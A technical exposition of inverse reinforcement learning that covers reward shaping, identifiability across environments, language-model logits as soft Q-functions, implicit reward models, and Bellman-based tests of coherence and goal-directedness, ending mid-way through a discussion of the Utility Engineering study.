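Fu, Luo and Levine's adversarial IRL (2018) can restrict the reward to depend only on the state. It learns this reward together with a separate potential, which is meant to absorb the shaping, and then discards the potential. For the softly optimal agent in our example, only one state-only reward fits the advantages of −0.9 and −1.9. It is about −1.11 for every step taken from A or B. An agent with this reward still finishes from B when "go" is broken, because going back would mean receiving that negative reward at every step forever.

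The method assumes that the real reward depends only on the state, but in this task it also depends on the action, because only finishing earns 10. If "stay" began to lead from A straight to T, the agent should still go to B and finish, which is worth 9 under the real reward. With the inferred reward of −1.11 per step, it would take the new exit instead, because one step gives a total of −1.11 and two steps give −2.11 after discounting.

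### Watching the agent in several environments

The observer can also learn more about the reward by changing the environment. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a cell x. It might care only about x, or it might also like a cell y on that path. The observer can build walls and watch again. If the agent now makes a detour through y, it must value y, and if it chooses y when x is much further away, the observer can learn something about their relative worth from the distances.

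Amin and Singh first suppose that the experimenter can choose any dynamics. They assume that the agent is optimal and that its reward depends only on the state. The experimenter begins by letting the agent choose between remaining in one state forever and moving to another. The experimenter can test many pairs at once, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. A second series of experiments finds the worst state.

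In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The experimenter adjusts α to find the point at which the agent switches. For example, if four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the agent in the second state accepts the gamble as long as α is below ⅔, so that state's reward is one third of the way from the worst to the best. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the desired precision. For 1,000 states and a precision of 0.001, about 30 are enough.

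This identifies the reward up to a scale factor and a constant, which is the most an optimal agent's behaviour can reveal. But an experimenter can rarely rearrange the world so freely. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only place walls in a 10 × 10 grid. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They tried 100 random mazes, with several settings of the rule for choosing among rewards, but even the best estimate from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 in at least one cell. They recommend choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining rewards as possible, and prove that this strategy needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible one.

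A Q-value combines the immediate reward with the value of what comes later. With softly optimal agents, observing behaviour in two environments is often enough to separate these parts. Cao and colleagues consider two agents that have the same reward but different discount factors or dynamics. The parts can be separated because the agents weigh or reach the future differently while their immediate rewards stay the same.

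Suppose two agents follow the Boltzmann rule in the A-B-T example, one with γ = 0.9 and the other with γ = 0.5. We infer from the second agent's choices that its advantages are −2.5 for staying and −7.5 for going back. Let v be the first agent's unknown values and u the second agent's.

| Action | Reward implied by the first agent | Reward implied by the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| stay | −0.9 + 0.1v(A) | −2.5 + 0.5u(A) |
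| go | v(A) − 0.9v(B) | u(A) − 0.5u(B) |
| back | −1.9 + v(B) − 0.9v(A) | −7.5 + u(B) − 0.5u(A) |
| finish | v(B) | u(B) |

The two entries in each row must be equal, which gives four equations for four unknown values. The only solution is v(A) = 9, v(B) = 10, u(A) = 5 and u(B) = 10, so the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 10. An evaluator that scores A at 5 and B at 2 now fails the Bellman test for γ = 0.9, although its scores fit either agent's behaviour taken alone.

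In practice, the evidence may be weak. If the agents had the shaped reward instead, the second agent's advantage for going back would be −4.3 rather than −7.5. With β = 1, it would go back about 1.3% of the time instead of 0.06%, so the observer would need many visits to B to tell the two rewards apart. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward if the equations are nearly redundant.

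Their condition for identification is that the two environments be "value-distinguishing". Suppose that w and w̃ assign a number to each state and satisfy

w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for every state and action

where the marks on the right indicate the second environment. The condition requires that at least one of w and w̃ then be constant. Otherwise, the observer could add the left-hand side to the reward without changing either agent's behaviour. Constants are always possible in an MDP without terminal states, but in the A-B-T example, fixing the value of T at zero removes even this freedom.

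*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns this into a condition that a computer can check. For each action a, one places the matrices I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side, where T¹ₐ and T²ₐ contain the transition probabilities in the two environments, then stacks the results for all actions. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the combined matrix has rank 2n − 1, so that only one combination of the 2n unknown values remains free. If the agents differ only in their discount factors, the condition is simply that the actions have sufficiently different effects. This simpler condition also determines whether one agent's behaviour identifies a reward that depends only on the state, assuming such a reward exists.

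Some rewards remain hidden no matter how many agents we observe. Suppose the state includes the weather, which the agent can't influence. Adding 5 to the reward on every rainy day affects all policies equally, so we can't tell from the agent's choices whether it likes rain. The paper proves that such outside variables always prevent full identification, even if they behave differently in each environment. They are common in economics, where customer demand and the stock market are often treated as outside variables. The ambiguity does no harm as long as the agent can't influence the weather. The paper also gives conditions under which an incompletely identified reward is still good enough to train an agent for a new environment.

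A deadline can serve the same purpose as a second environment. On the last step, an agent's choices depend only on immediate rewards, assuming that the state it ends in carries no further reward. At that point, finishing from B beats going back by 10 in the real task, but by only 6.4 under the shaped table. Cao and colleagues prove that how a softly optimal agent's behaviour changes as a deadline approaches can identify its reward up to a constant. The result requires that the agent can reach every state by the deadline and that its possible action sequences divide its time among the states in sufficiently varied ways.

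### Telling equivalent rewards from different ones

To compare a reward learned by an IRL method with another method's result or with a known task, it is better to first convert each reward to a canonical form, a standard version that all equivalent rewards share. Comparing the numbers directly is misleading because rewards such as 0, 0, 0, 10 and −0.4, 3.2, −4.4, 2 look unrelated but differ only by shaping.

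Choose one policy π and use it for every reward we want to compare. For each reward, compute the policy's values V^π and subtract the part of the reward that shaping could have produced:

C(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(s′)]

The canonical form of a reward is the advantage of each action under π. Shaping with Φ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward and lowers V^π(s) by Φ(s), so the terms in Φ cancel in the advantage. Conversely, if two rewards have the same canonical form, the difference between their expected rewards has the form of a shaping term, with the difference between their values as the potential.

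The policy of going and finishing has a value V^π of 9 at A and 10 at B under the real task. Under both the shaped task and the shaped zero reward, its values are 5 at A and 2 at B. Under the state-only reward, which gives 0.5 at A and −2.5 at B, its values are −1.75 at A and −2.5 at B.

| Reward | stay | go | back | finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real task | −0.9 | 0 | −1.9 | 0 |
| Shaped real task | −0.9 | 0 | −1.9 | 0 |
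| Shaped zero reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State-only reward | 0.675 | 0 | −1.575 | 0 |

The first two rewards are equivalent, and the third is equivalent to a reward of zero everywhere. The last differs from all the others, and its positive entry means that staying at A would improve on the chosen policy.

If the reward for finishing were 20 instead of 10, every entry for the real task would double. We can remove such differences in scale by dividing each canonical form by its largest absolute value, unless all the entries are zero. Both versions of the task then become −0.47, 0, −1 and 0. STARC, a family of measures of the distance between rewards, removes shaping, adjusts the scale and measures how far apart the results are. An earlier method, EPIC, removes shaping with averages over a fixed distribution of states and actions instead of a policy's values, and then compares the results by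 their correlation.

The canonical form depends on the dynamics, because V^π and the expected next value both depend on them. When "go" is broken, the policy of going and finishing is worth 0 from A and 10 from B under the real reward, but 32 and 2 under the shaped table. The canonical forms are then 0, 0, −10, 0 and −3.6, 0, 22.4, 0. An agent at B should now go back under the shaped table but not under the real reward, even though the two were equivalent in the original environment. Checking whether an inferred reward is safe to reuse therefore requires comparing it with the real one under the new dynamics, which we can do only if we know the real reward or have further evidence about it.

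## Does a language model satisfy a Bellman equation for some reward?

Every language model of the usual kind exactly satisfies a soft Bellman equation for some reward, even before training. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and picks a token with probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. This is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, so the logits can serve as a soft Q-function. Every Q-function has a recovered reward, so the logits have one too.

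### Text generation as a decision process

In the token-level MDP, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The dynamics are deterministic because each action adds its token to the text. A special end token leads to the terminal state. The discount factor is 1, which caused trouble in the A-B-T example because the agent could loop. Text can't loop, since every token makes the state longer. If length is limited, we can compute the values backwards from the end, so the Bellman equation has only one solution for a given reward.

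Each state also contains the whole history, so a reward for the last token can depend on everything before it. The limits on Markov rewards therefore don't apply here.

Write q(s,a) for the logit of token a after text s, and let

V(s) = log Σ exp q(s,a), summing over all tokens a

This is the soft version of the maximum. The soft Bellman equation requires each logit to equal an immediate reward plus the value of the text that results, so the reward must be

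r(s,a) = q(s,a) − V(s followed by a)

or just q(s,a) if the token ends the text. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, prove that this is a bijection: each table of logits gives exactly one reward, and each reward gives exactly one table of logits. It is the undiscounted, soft form of the inverse Bellman operator. Under the recovered reward, the model is softly optimal: it maximises expected reward plus entropy, the bonus for unpredictability.

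Their derivation starts from the chain rule of probability, by which the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm of each token's probability is q(s,a) − V(s). In the sum over a whole text, every V except the first combines with the logit of the previous token to make a reward, which leaves

log P(text) = r₁ + r₂ + … − V(prompt)

The probability of a complete text is therefore proportional to the exponential of its total reward. A model that scores whole texts this way is an energy-based model whose energy is minus the score. Dai and Du (2026) treat language models the same way in their tutorial, *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, summing the negative logarithms of the conditional probabilities to get an energy.

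### An example with two tokens

Suppose there are only two tokens, x and y, and every text has exactly two of them. The logits for the first token are 1 for x and 0 for y. After x, both logits are 0. After y, they are 2 for x and 0 for y. The soft values of the two intermediate states are

V(after x) = log(1 + 1) = 0.693

V(after y) = log(e² + 1) = 2.127

The reward for starting with x is 1 − 0.693 = 0.307, and the reward for starting with y is 0 − 2.127 = −2.127. The second token ends the text, so its reward equals its logit.

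| Text | First reward | Second reward | Total | exp(total) | Share of the sum | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xx | 0.307 | 0 | 0.307 | 1.359 | 0.366 | 0.731 × 0.5 = 0.366 |
| xy | 0.307 | 0 | 0.307 | 1.359 | 0.366 | 0.731 × 0.5 = 0.366 |
| yx | −2.127 | 2 | −0.127 | 0.881 | 0.237 | 0.269 × 0.881 = 0.237 |
| yy | −2.127 | 0 | −2.127 | 0.119 | 0.032 | 0.269 × 0.119 = 0.032 |

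The model earns an average reward of 0.126 and has an entropy of 1.187, which add up to 1.313, the soft value of the starting state. An agent that always starts with x and then tosses a coin earns a higher reward, 0.307, but its entropy is only 0.693, so its total is 1.

Adding 5 to both logits after y makes them 7 and 5 but doesn't change the model's behavior, because only the difference between the logits affects its choice. The reward for starting with y falls to −7.127, and the rewards for the tokens after it rise to 7 and 5, so the total reward for each text stays the same. This is potential-based shaping with Φ = −5 after y and Φ = 0 elsewhere.

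We can also subtract V(s) from every logit in each state, which makes every soft value zero. Each token's reward is then its log-probability, as in the zero-value case of Cao and colleagues' theorem. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses this version in a proof. With the original logits as rewards, starting with y incurs a loss of 2.127 that seems to be justified by what can follow, but with the log-probabilities as rewards, the same behaviour requires no looking ahead.

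### What follows about planning

As with any Q-function, this holds whether or not the logits come from training. An untrained network that produces gibberish is softly optimal for a reward that favours its particular gibberish. The algebra alone therefore cannot show that a model plans or has goals. Showing that requires other evidence, such as measurements of the model's preferences over outcomes.

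Language models usually learn by predicting each token from the correct text before it, a method known as teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan argued in 2024 that this objective is short-sighted and leads to failures in planning. Blondel and colleagues reply that its optimal solution is not short-sighted. They prove that next-token training has the same optimum as training an energy-based model on whole texts, provided that both models can represent any function and that training reaches the minimum.

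Suppose someone had fixed the total rewards of the four texts in advance. A model that matches the resulting distribution must start with x 73.1% of the time. That figure depends on both continuations of x and both continuations of y, so the model's first choice must reflect what could come later. Blondel and colleagues conclude that failures of planning come from the difficulty of reaching the optimum rather than from the objective.

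The ICML 2026 lay summary of *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* puts this more strongly, describing a perfect next-token predictor as "inherently acting as if it had planned out its entire response in advance". The "as if" is necessary because the theorem is about the model's probabilities, not how the model computes them. A lookup table with the right probabilities would also satisfy it.

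The bijection holds for any logits, but the claim about lookahead depends on training to the optimum. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem ignores errors in optimisation and approximation, and that it is hard for a network to estimate the value of all possible continuations from the text so far. They also bound the effect of errors for a given reward. If every logit is within ε of its ideal value, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal distribution and the model's, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most 2Tε for texts of up to T tokens. For 1,000 tokens and an error of 0.01, the bound is 20, which is too loose to guarantee that the distributions are similar.

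The experiments used networks with at most about 77,000 parameters and at most 65,536 possible texts, so that the researchers could calculate every sum exactly. The two kinds of model reached the same loss. After conversion, their logits nearly matched once the researchers subtracted the average logit in each state, because the overall level is arbitrary. When the target distribution was concentrated almost entirely on one text, the models' distributions converged but their logits did not. These experiments support the theorem in cases small enough to check, but they don't show how close a large language model comes to the optimum.

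### Rewards in models trained on preferences

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) had already concluded that a language model is "always the optimal soft Q-functions for some reward function". It noted that this reward might not be "smooth or well-behaved", and that shifting all the logits in a state by the same amount changes the reward only by potential-based shaping.

They wanted to explain direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on pairs of responses, one of which people preferred, without first training a separate reward model. They showed that the trained model implicitly gives each token the reward

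β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s))

where π_ref is the model before preference training and β is a constant. If training succeeds, this differs from the reward behind the preferences only by shaping, with the soft value as the potential. Comparisons between complete responses to the same prompt come out the same under both.

The theory guarantees that such token rewards exist, but not that they are useful. To examine this, Rafailov and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. In one example, they took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. Both errors stood out in the token rewards, even though the training data compared only whole summaries. This is encouraging, but the researchers present it as a qualitative observation.

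They also tested beam search, which keeps several promising partial texts at each step instead of one. Another telescoping sum shows that the most probable text under the ideal model is also the one with the highest reward, including the bonus for staying close to π_ref. Keeping five candidates raised the win rate, the share of the model's summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-preferred ones, by 10–15%. With more candidates, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which the researchers interpret as a sign of over-optimising an imperfect reward.

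### Rewards in models without preference training

Li and colleagues went further and proposed that next-token training already provides a general reward model. They recover the reward from the logits and call it "endogenous". In their formula, the total reward for a response is a constant times its log-probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The reward therefore ranks two responses to the same prompt by their probability under the model. Whether people would agree with that ranking has to be tested.

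On RM-Bench, a benchmark in which a reward model chooses the better of two responses, the endogenous reward of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did about as well as the best of four trained reward models. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, and the last column averages three difficulty levels.

| Method | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
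| Best trained reward model | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
| Best alternative without training | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 64.6 |

The endogenous reward did much better than the trained model on chat but slightly worse in the other three areas. On the hardest pairs it was right 49.4% of the time, about as often as guessing. Its judgements also depended on the prompt. It chose the preferred response in 76.9% of academic pairs when the prompt described academic preferences, compared with 30.4% when the prompt described entertainment preferences.

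Li and colleagues also argue theoretically that their reward should work. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that their argument assumes the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations. More exactly, Li and colleagues assume that the writer of the text is softly optimal for the true reward. By the bijection, any distribution of text is softly optimal for some reward, so they need to assume that this reward is the one people care about. They accept that no amount of text could identify the true reward itself, and instead bound the error in comparisons between responses, using the largest error in the model's log-probabilities.

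Li and colleagues then used the reward to train the original model. If the training objective included the same entropy bonus, this would change nothing, because the model is already softly optimal. Their theorem drops the bonus, so the new policy maximises reward alone. In the two-token example, the model would always start with x, which raises its average reward from 0.126 to 0.307. In general, this kind of training makes responses that were already probable more likely. Li and colleagues prove an upper bound on the new policy's shortfall that grows in proportion to the length of the response, while the bound for the original model grows with the square of the length. Because these are only upper bounds, they don't guarantee that the new policy has the smaller shortfall.

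In their experiment, a 7-billion-parameter maths model's average score across five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. The gains ranged from 1.4 points on the AIME competition to 10.7 on Minerva. In their example, the original model drifted into nonsense and Python code, while the retrained one solved the problem concisely. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect less rambling rather than better mathematical judgement. Li and colleagues describe their results as initial and warn that a model trained on its own reward could amplify its biases.

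### Sensitivity to wording

A reward based on token probabilities may depend too much on the exact words. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit reward models, which use DPO's log-ratio, with explicit ones, which compute a score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. They trained both kinds from the same language models on the same preferences.

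In a controlled test, four small language models were trained as explicit or implicit reward models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly because they had learned to prefer particular words.

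Razin and colleagues trace this to how training changes the rewards. Updating an explicit model changes the rewards of other responses according to how similar their internal representations are to those of the training responses, and these representations tend to reflect meaning. Updating an implicit model makes the tokens of the preferred response more probable. The probabilities at each position must sum to 1, so this can make other tokens less probable, including ones that would express the same meaning.

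The gap was smaller in more realistic tests with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the explicit models did not always do better. The table shows the proportion of pairs that each kind of model ranked correctly.

| Training preferences | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind of data | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| General chat | Paraphrases and translations | 0.665 | 0.602 |
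| General chat | Maths and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Maths | Same kind of data | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Maths | A different set of maths responses | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

Razin and colleagues tested whether implicit models do worse because they must learn to produce good responses as well as recognise them. They used Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Implicit models recognised correct routes in 99.3% of test pairs but never produced one, so they did not need to be able to generate a correct route to recognise one.

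This tests the endogenous reward only indirectly, because that reward involves no training on preferences. But Razin and colleagues still found a gap after removing π_ref, and without π_ref the implicit reward is a multiple of the log-probability, as in Li and colleagues' formula. Li and colleagues' reward will also favour a common wording over a rare one with the same meaning.

### Using the logits as evidence

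*LC-ERD* (2026), which builds on the endogenous reward, argues that the structure of a transformer, the standard network for language models, makes the recovered reward unique. The logits determine a unique reward, but the architecture does not fix their overall level. A transformer computes each token's logit by multiplying an internal vector h by that token's row of weights. Adding the same vector c to every row adds c·h to every logit, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but changes its reward by potential-based shaping. *LC-ERD* gets a single reward by selecting the one with the smallest norm, a measure of overall size, but this preference for small rewards is the researchers' choice.

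The level of the logits may still carry information, because training could leave a pattern in it that the model's choices don't require. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) measured −V(s) for a 3-billion-parameter model playing Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Averaged over the tokens that specified the model's moves, it had a correlation of 0.54 with how much the rewards varied between attempts. For the tokens in which the model reasoned about its moves, the correlation was indistinguishable from noise, and neither result follows from the algebra.

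*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) instead searches inside the network for neurons that predict the model's chance of eventually reaching a correct answer. It offers the soft Bellman relation as motivation for the search, "not as rigorous proof". The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of the logits, so a neuron's predictions can be wrong.

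## What restrictions on the reward make the test informative?

Scores can fail the Bellman test only when the equations outnumber the free rewards, so any rule that removes enough free rewards makes the test informative. The table shows how many conditions the scores in the A-B-T example must still meet after we choose the free rewards to fit them as well as possible.

| What the reward may depend on | Free rewards | Conditions on V | Conditions on Q |
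|---|---|---|---|
| Current state and action | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| State the agent arrives in | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Current state | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Only finishing can pay | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Nothing, because the reward is known | 0 | 2 | 4 |

### Rewards that depend only on the state

If the reward depends only on the current state, any V still passes, but a Q-function passes only if its recovered reward is the same for every action in a state:

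Q(s,a) − γE[maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)] = R(s) for every action a

Requiring all actions in a state to have the same reward gives n(k − 1) conditions for n states and k actions. The arbitrary scores 7, 1, 4 and 3 fail because they imply a reward of 0.7 for staying at A and −2.6 for going. Under this rule, two actions in the same state can differ in score only because of where they lead. Staying leads to a state whose best score is 7, and going leads to one whose best score is 4. Staying should therefore score 0.9 × (7 − 4) = 2.7 more than going, but it scores 6 more.

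The correct Q-function for the real task also fails. Its recovered rewards at B are 0 for going back and 10 for finishing, which no single reward for B can match. The rule is wrong for this task, because the real reward depends on the action. If we instead let the reward depend only on the state the agent arrives in, the 10 can be a reward for reaching T. The only remaining condition is that staying and going back must have the same score, because both lead to A. The correct Q-function gives both 8.1 and passes, while the arbitrary one gives them 7 and 4 and fails. A failure under any such rule can mean that the scores are inconsistent or that the rule is wrong for the task.

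### Reward only at the end

State values can fail once we know that some states pay nothing. Suppose that only finishing can earn a reward, of some unknown size z. The optimality equations are then

V(A) = max{0.9V(A), 0.9V(B)}

V(B) = max{0.9V(A), z}

If z is positive, the solution is V(B) = z and V(A) = 0.9z. If z is zero or negative, the agent loses nothing by never finishing, and both values are zero. So the pairs that pass are those with V(A) = 0.9V(B) and V(B) ≥ 0, which form a half-line in the plane of all pairs.

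The evaluator that scores A at 5 and B at 2 fails for every value of the final reward z. The Bellman error at A is still −0.5. At B, going back is worth 4.5 by the evaluator's own scores, so the backup is at least 4.5 and the error is at least 2.5. Under the real reward the error at B was 8, so changing z can reduce it by at most 5.5.

A pair of scores chosen at random would almost never fall on the half-line, so passing the test is some evidence that the scores are consistent with each other. It is not evidence about the size of the reward, because (9, 10), (4.5, 5) and (90, 100) all pass. An evaluator that scores everything at zero also passes.

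The same reasoning applies to part of an environment. At any state where every action is known to give zero reward, the value must equal γ times the best expected next value, whatever the rewards are elsewhere.

### Wentworth's number game

In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, Wentworth argues that this restriction captures what people want from a test of coherence. His example is a game in which a player holds a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it. On each turn the player can add 2, subtract 1, double the number if it is divisible by 5, or apply a rule that halves an even number and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. A move that would take the number out of the range does nothing. The player is rewarded only at the end, and the reward can be any function of the final number.

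A program can solve the game by working backwards and storing the best final utility that the player can reach from each number at each time. If the utility is the final number itself, holding 97 with one turn left is worth 99, because the player can add 2. From 23, the four moves lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70, so the stored values must satisfy

V(23, time 5) = max{V(23, time 6), V(25, time 6), V(22, time 6), V(70, time 6)}

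This condition contains no reward or discount factor. The final utility appears only in the values at the last time, so Wentworth describes the conditions as a property of the environment rather than of the agent's goals. The 100 final values can be anything, and each of the 1,000 earlier values has its own condition. If any condition fails, the values are wrong for every possible utility of the final number. If they all hold, the values are right for the utility given by the final values, and a player who always moves to the highest-valued next number achieves the best possible result.

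We can therefore test a system without knowing its goal, as long as that goal concerns the final state. Wentworth accepts that the test is uninformative without this restriction, because any value function fits some utility over short-term outcomes. A comment under the essay shows how to construct that utility. Apart from a reversed sign, it is the reward obtained by shaping a zero reward without discounting.

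### Choices that fit no final utility

Often an observer can see a system's choices but not its values. Wentworth then looks for any coherent values that would fit the choices. Suppose that at time 1 a system swaps a cookie for a carrot when it could keep the cookie. If it starts with a carrot, it swaps it for a pizza, and if it starts with a pizza, it swaps it for a cookie. The values at time 2 would have to satisfy

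V(carrot) > V(cookie), V(pizza) > V(carrot) and V(cookie) > V(pizza)

which is impossible. The strict inequalities assume that the system chooses at random between equally good options. If it can break ties in any way it likes, each ">" becomes "≥" and the three values must be equal. With enough circular choices, the only values left are the trivial ones, which give every outcome the same score. Those fit any behaviour, so a test based on choices has to exclude them.

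All three comparisons concern what the system holds at time 2. This rules out the defence that the person who kept trading fruit for pennies could use, that the same fruit at two different times counts as two different outcomes. But the observer needs to know what the system would do from three different starting points, and a single run shows only one.

Wentworth's follow-up, *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), shows exactly which policies fit only trivial values. It assumes a deterministic MDP with no reward before the final time. Suppose a policy can move to either X or Y from two states at the same time step, and it moves to X from one and to Y from the other. If the policy is optimal, X and Y must have equal value, and so must the final states the policy reaches from them. The policy fits only trivial values exactly when a chain of such equalities connects all the final states.

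For example, suppose every state can be reached from every other in one step, and the policy always stays in its current state. Whatever state it starts in, it passes up all the others, so every state would have to be the best. A rock counts as a utility maximiser if utility can depend on whole histories, but something that could move anywhere and never did would fail this test. An actual rock has no alternatives, so the test gives no information about it.

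The post compares rewards with electric charges. Charges placed everywhere can produce practically any field, but in a vacuum the field must obey equations that an observer can check without knowing where the charges are. The post also sketches an approximate version of the theorem, in which the values must be nearly equal if nearly optimal behaviour includes inconsistent choices. The theorem doesn't cover agents that are uncertain about which state they are in.

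The same restriction had come up a few months earlier, in the comments on Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*. One commenter proposed checking learned values against a Bellman equation with no immediate payoff. A reply objected that the post starts from a policy and an MDP without rewards, and that some value function always fits those. The next comment answered that this is true only if the equation allows a payoff at every step. Without immediate payoffs, a policy that moves from A to B when it could stay at A, and from B to A when it could stay at B, can be fitted only if A and B have equal value.

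A further comment accepted this and suggested drawing a boundary around a part of the MDP that contains no rewards, so that the agent can get reward only by leaving it. A coherent policy should then take the shortest path to whichever exit it chooses. For any two exits, it should prefer one unless the other is closer by at least some fixed number of steps.

Discounting determines that number. With γ = 0.9, an exit worth 20 is worth 20 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 10.6 from six steps away and 20 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 9.6 from seven. The agent should therefore prefer the exit worth 20 to an adjacent exit worth 10 when the better exit is up to six steps further away. The break-even distance is log 2/log(1/0.9), or about 6.6 steps. Break-even distances are also additive. If a third exit has the same break-even distance over the one worth 20, the agent should choose it over the one worth 10 at up to 13.2 extra steps. A policy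 that went 20 extra steps for it would fit no set of exit rewards.

With discounting, an agent can also be optimal by never finishing. In the A-B-T example, moving between A and B forever is optimal if finishing carries a penalty, because every way of not finishing is worth 0. This can't happen in the number game, which ends after ten turns whatever the player does.

### Agents that care how they act

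A commenter on Wentworth's first essay objects that a system can have long-term goals without caring only about end states. For example, Bob wants to get out of debt but also wants "to always act with honor and integrity". Suppose he takes the smaller of two sums when getting the larger would require cheating, but takes the larger when he can get either one honestly. If the final state includes only his money, these choices are inconsistent, even though his reasoning is sound.

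*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* replies that coherence is always about utility over something specific. If a system fails the test for end states but still maximises some utility, that utility must give a lot of weight to what happens along the way. On this reading the test gives the right answer about Bob, who is not simply maximising his final wealth. This is a good defence of the test, but it means we could not infer from a failure that an agent is irrational, lacks goals or can be exploited.

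Another response is to record in the state whether Bob has ever cheated. His choices then fit a final utility that values both money and honesty. But every such addition weakens the test, because it separates situations that used to count as the same. If the state records the whole history, no two paths lead to the same state, so a policy can never make inconsistent choices between the same two options. Every deterministic policy then passes, because the final utility can subtract 1 for each departure from that policy.

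Language models are in this position, because each state contains all the text so far. For any model, we can give no reward until the text is complete and then give a reward equal to the logarithm of its probability. The model's behaviour is softly optimal for that reward, but its logits may still not be the correct values. With no reward before the end, each logit would have to equal the soft value of the text that results from adding its token. In the two-token example, the first logits were 1 for x and 0 for y, but the soft values after them were 0.693 and 2.127. Adding 0.307 to both logits after x and subtracting 2.127 from both logits after y removes the mismatch without changing the probability of any text, so the mismatch shows nothing about how the model behaves.

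### Weighting rewards instead of forbidding them

Xu, Ngo and Soto's own measure allows every reward but makes some more probable than others. They define the coherence of a policy as

P(policy | draw a random reward, then a random optimal policy for it) / P(policy | draw a policy at random)

A score above 1 means the policy is optimal for more of the random rewards than a typical policy is. In the basic version, every transition gets a reward drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. A second version favours simple rewards by choosing a random number of transitions and giving a reward only to those.

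The A-B-T example is small enough that we can calculate the scores directly under two restrictions on the reward. In the first, one of the four actions, chosen at random, gets a random reward and the others get nothing. In the second, only finishing can get a reward.

| Policy | Coherence if any one action may pay | Coherence if only finishing may pay |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at A, go back from B | 1 | 1 |
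| Go from A, go back from B | 1.5 | 1 |
| Stay at A, finish from B | 0.5 | 0 |
| Go from A, finish from B | 1 | 2 |

Under the first distribution, the most coherent policy moves between A and B forever, because a reward for either going or going back makes that policy optimal. Going and finishing is no more coherent than a random policy under the first distribution, but it is the most coherent policy under the second. The measure replaces a yes-or-no rule with a number, but the result still depends on which rewards the researcher considers likely.

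In larger MDPs this calculation is impractical, so Xu, Ngo and Soto trained a classifier to tell which of the two procedures had produced a given policy. If it assigns probability p to the random-reward procedure, the coherence is p/(1 − p). They used deterministic MDPs with ten states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, in which the agent could always stay in its current state.

The most useful feature was whether the policy ended up staying in one state forever. Policies that did were less likely to have come from a reward. Policies that passed through states with more ways out were more likely to have come from one. Combining features raised accuracy by only about 0.01 to 0.04, and a neural network was not noticeably better than logistic regression. The classifiers couldn't distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for rewards on every transition. With random, less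 structured transitions, the optimal policies were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, which left little for the measure to detect.

They describe the model as "somewhat hacky and inelegant" and say it would be hard to apply to real AI systems. A follow-up, *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies* (2024), applied it to policies in OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard reinforcement learning tasks. The classifiers agreed with the researchers on test cases that seemed intuitively coherent or incoherent. This is encouraging, but a formal measure was meant to reduce reliance on such intuitions.

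### Testing language models for instrumental values

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied an end-state restriction to language models. They asked models to choose between two described outcomes, presenting each pair many times and in both orders, and fitted a utility to each outcome to predict the choices. They then tested whether the models valued some outcomes as means to others.

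For this they wrote 20 small processes, each with two starting states and two terminal states. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't. If he works hard, he has a 70% chance of being promoted and a 30% chance of burning out and leaving the company. If he doesn't, the chances are 20% and 80%. The researchers fitted a value function with reward only at the terminal states and measured how far the model's utilities were from it. Without discounting, a perfect fit requires

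U(works hard) = 0.7U(promoted) + 0.3U(burns out)

U(does not) = 0.2U(promoted) + 0.8U(burns out)

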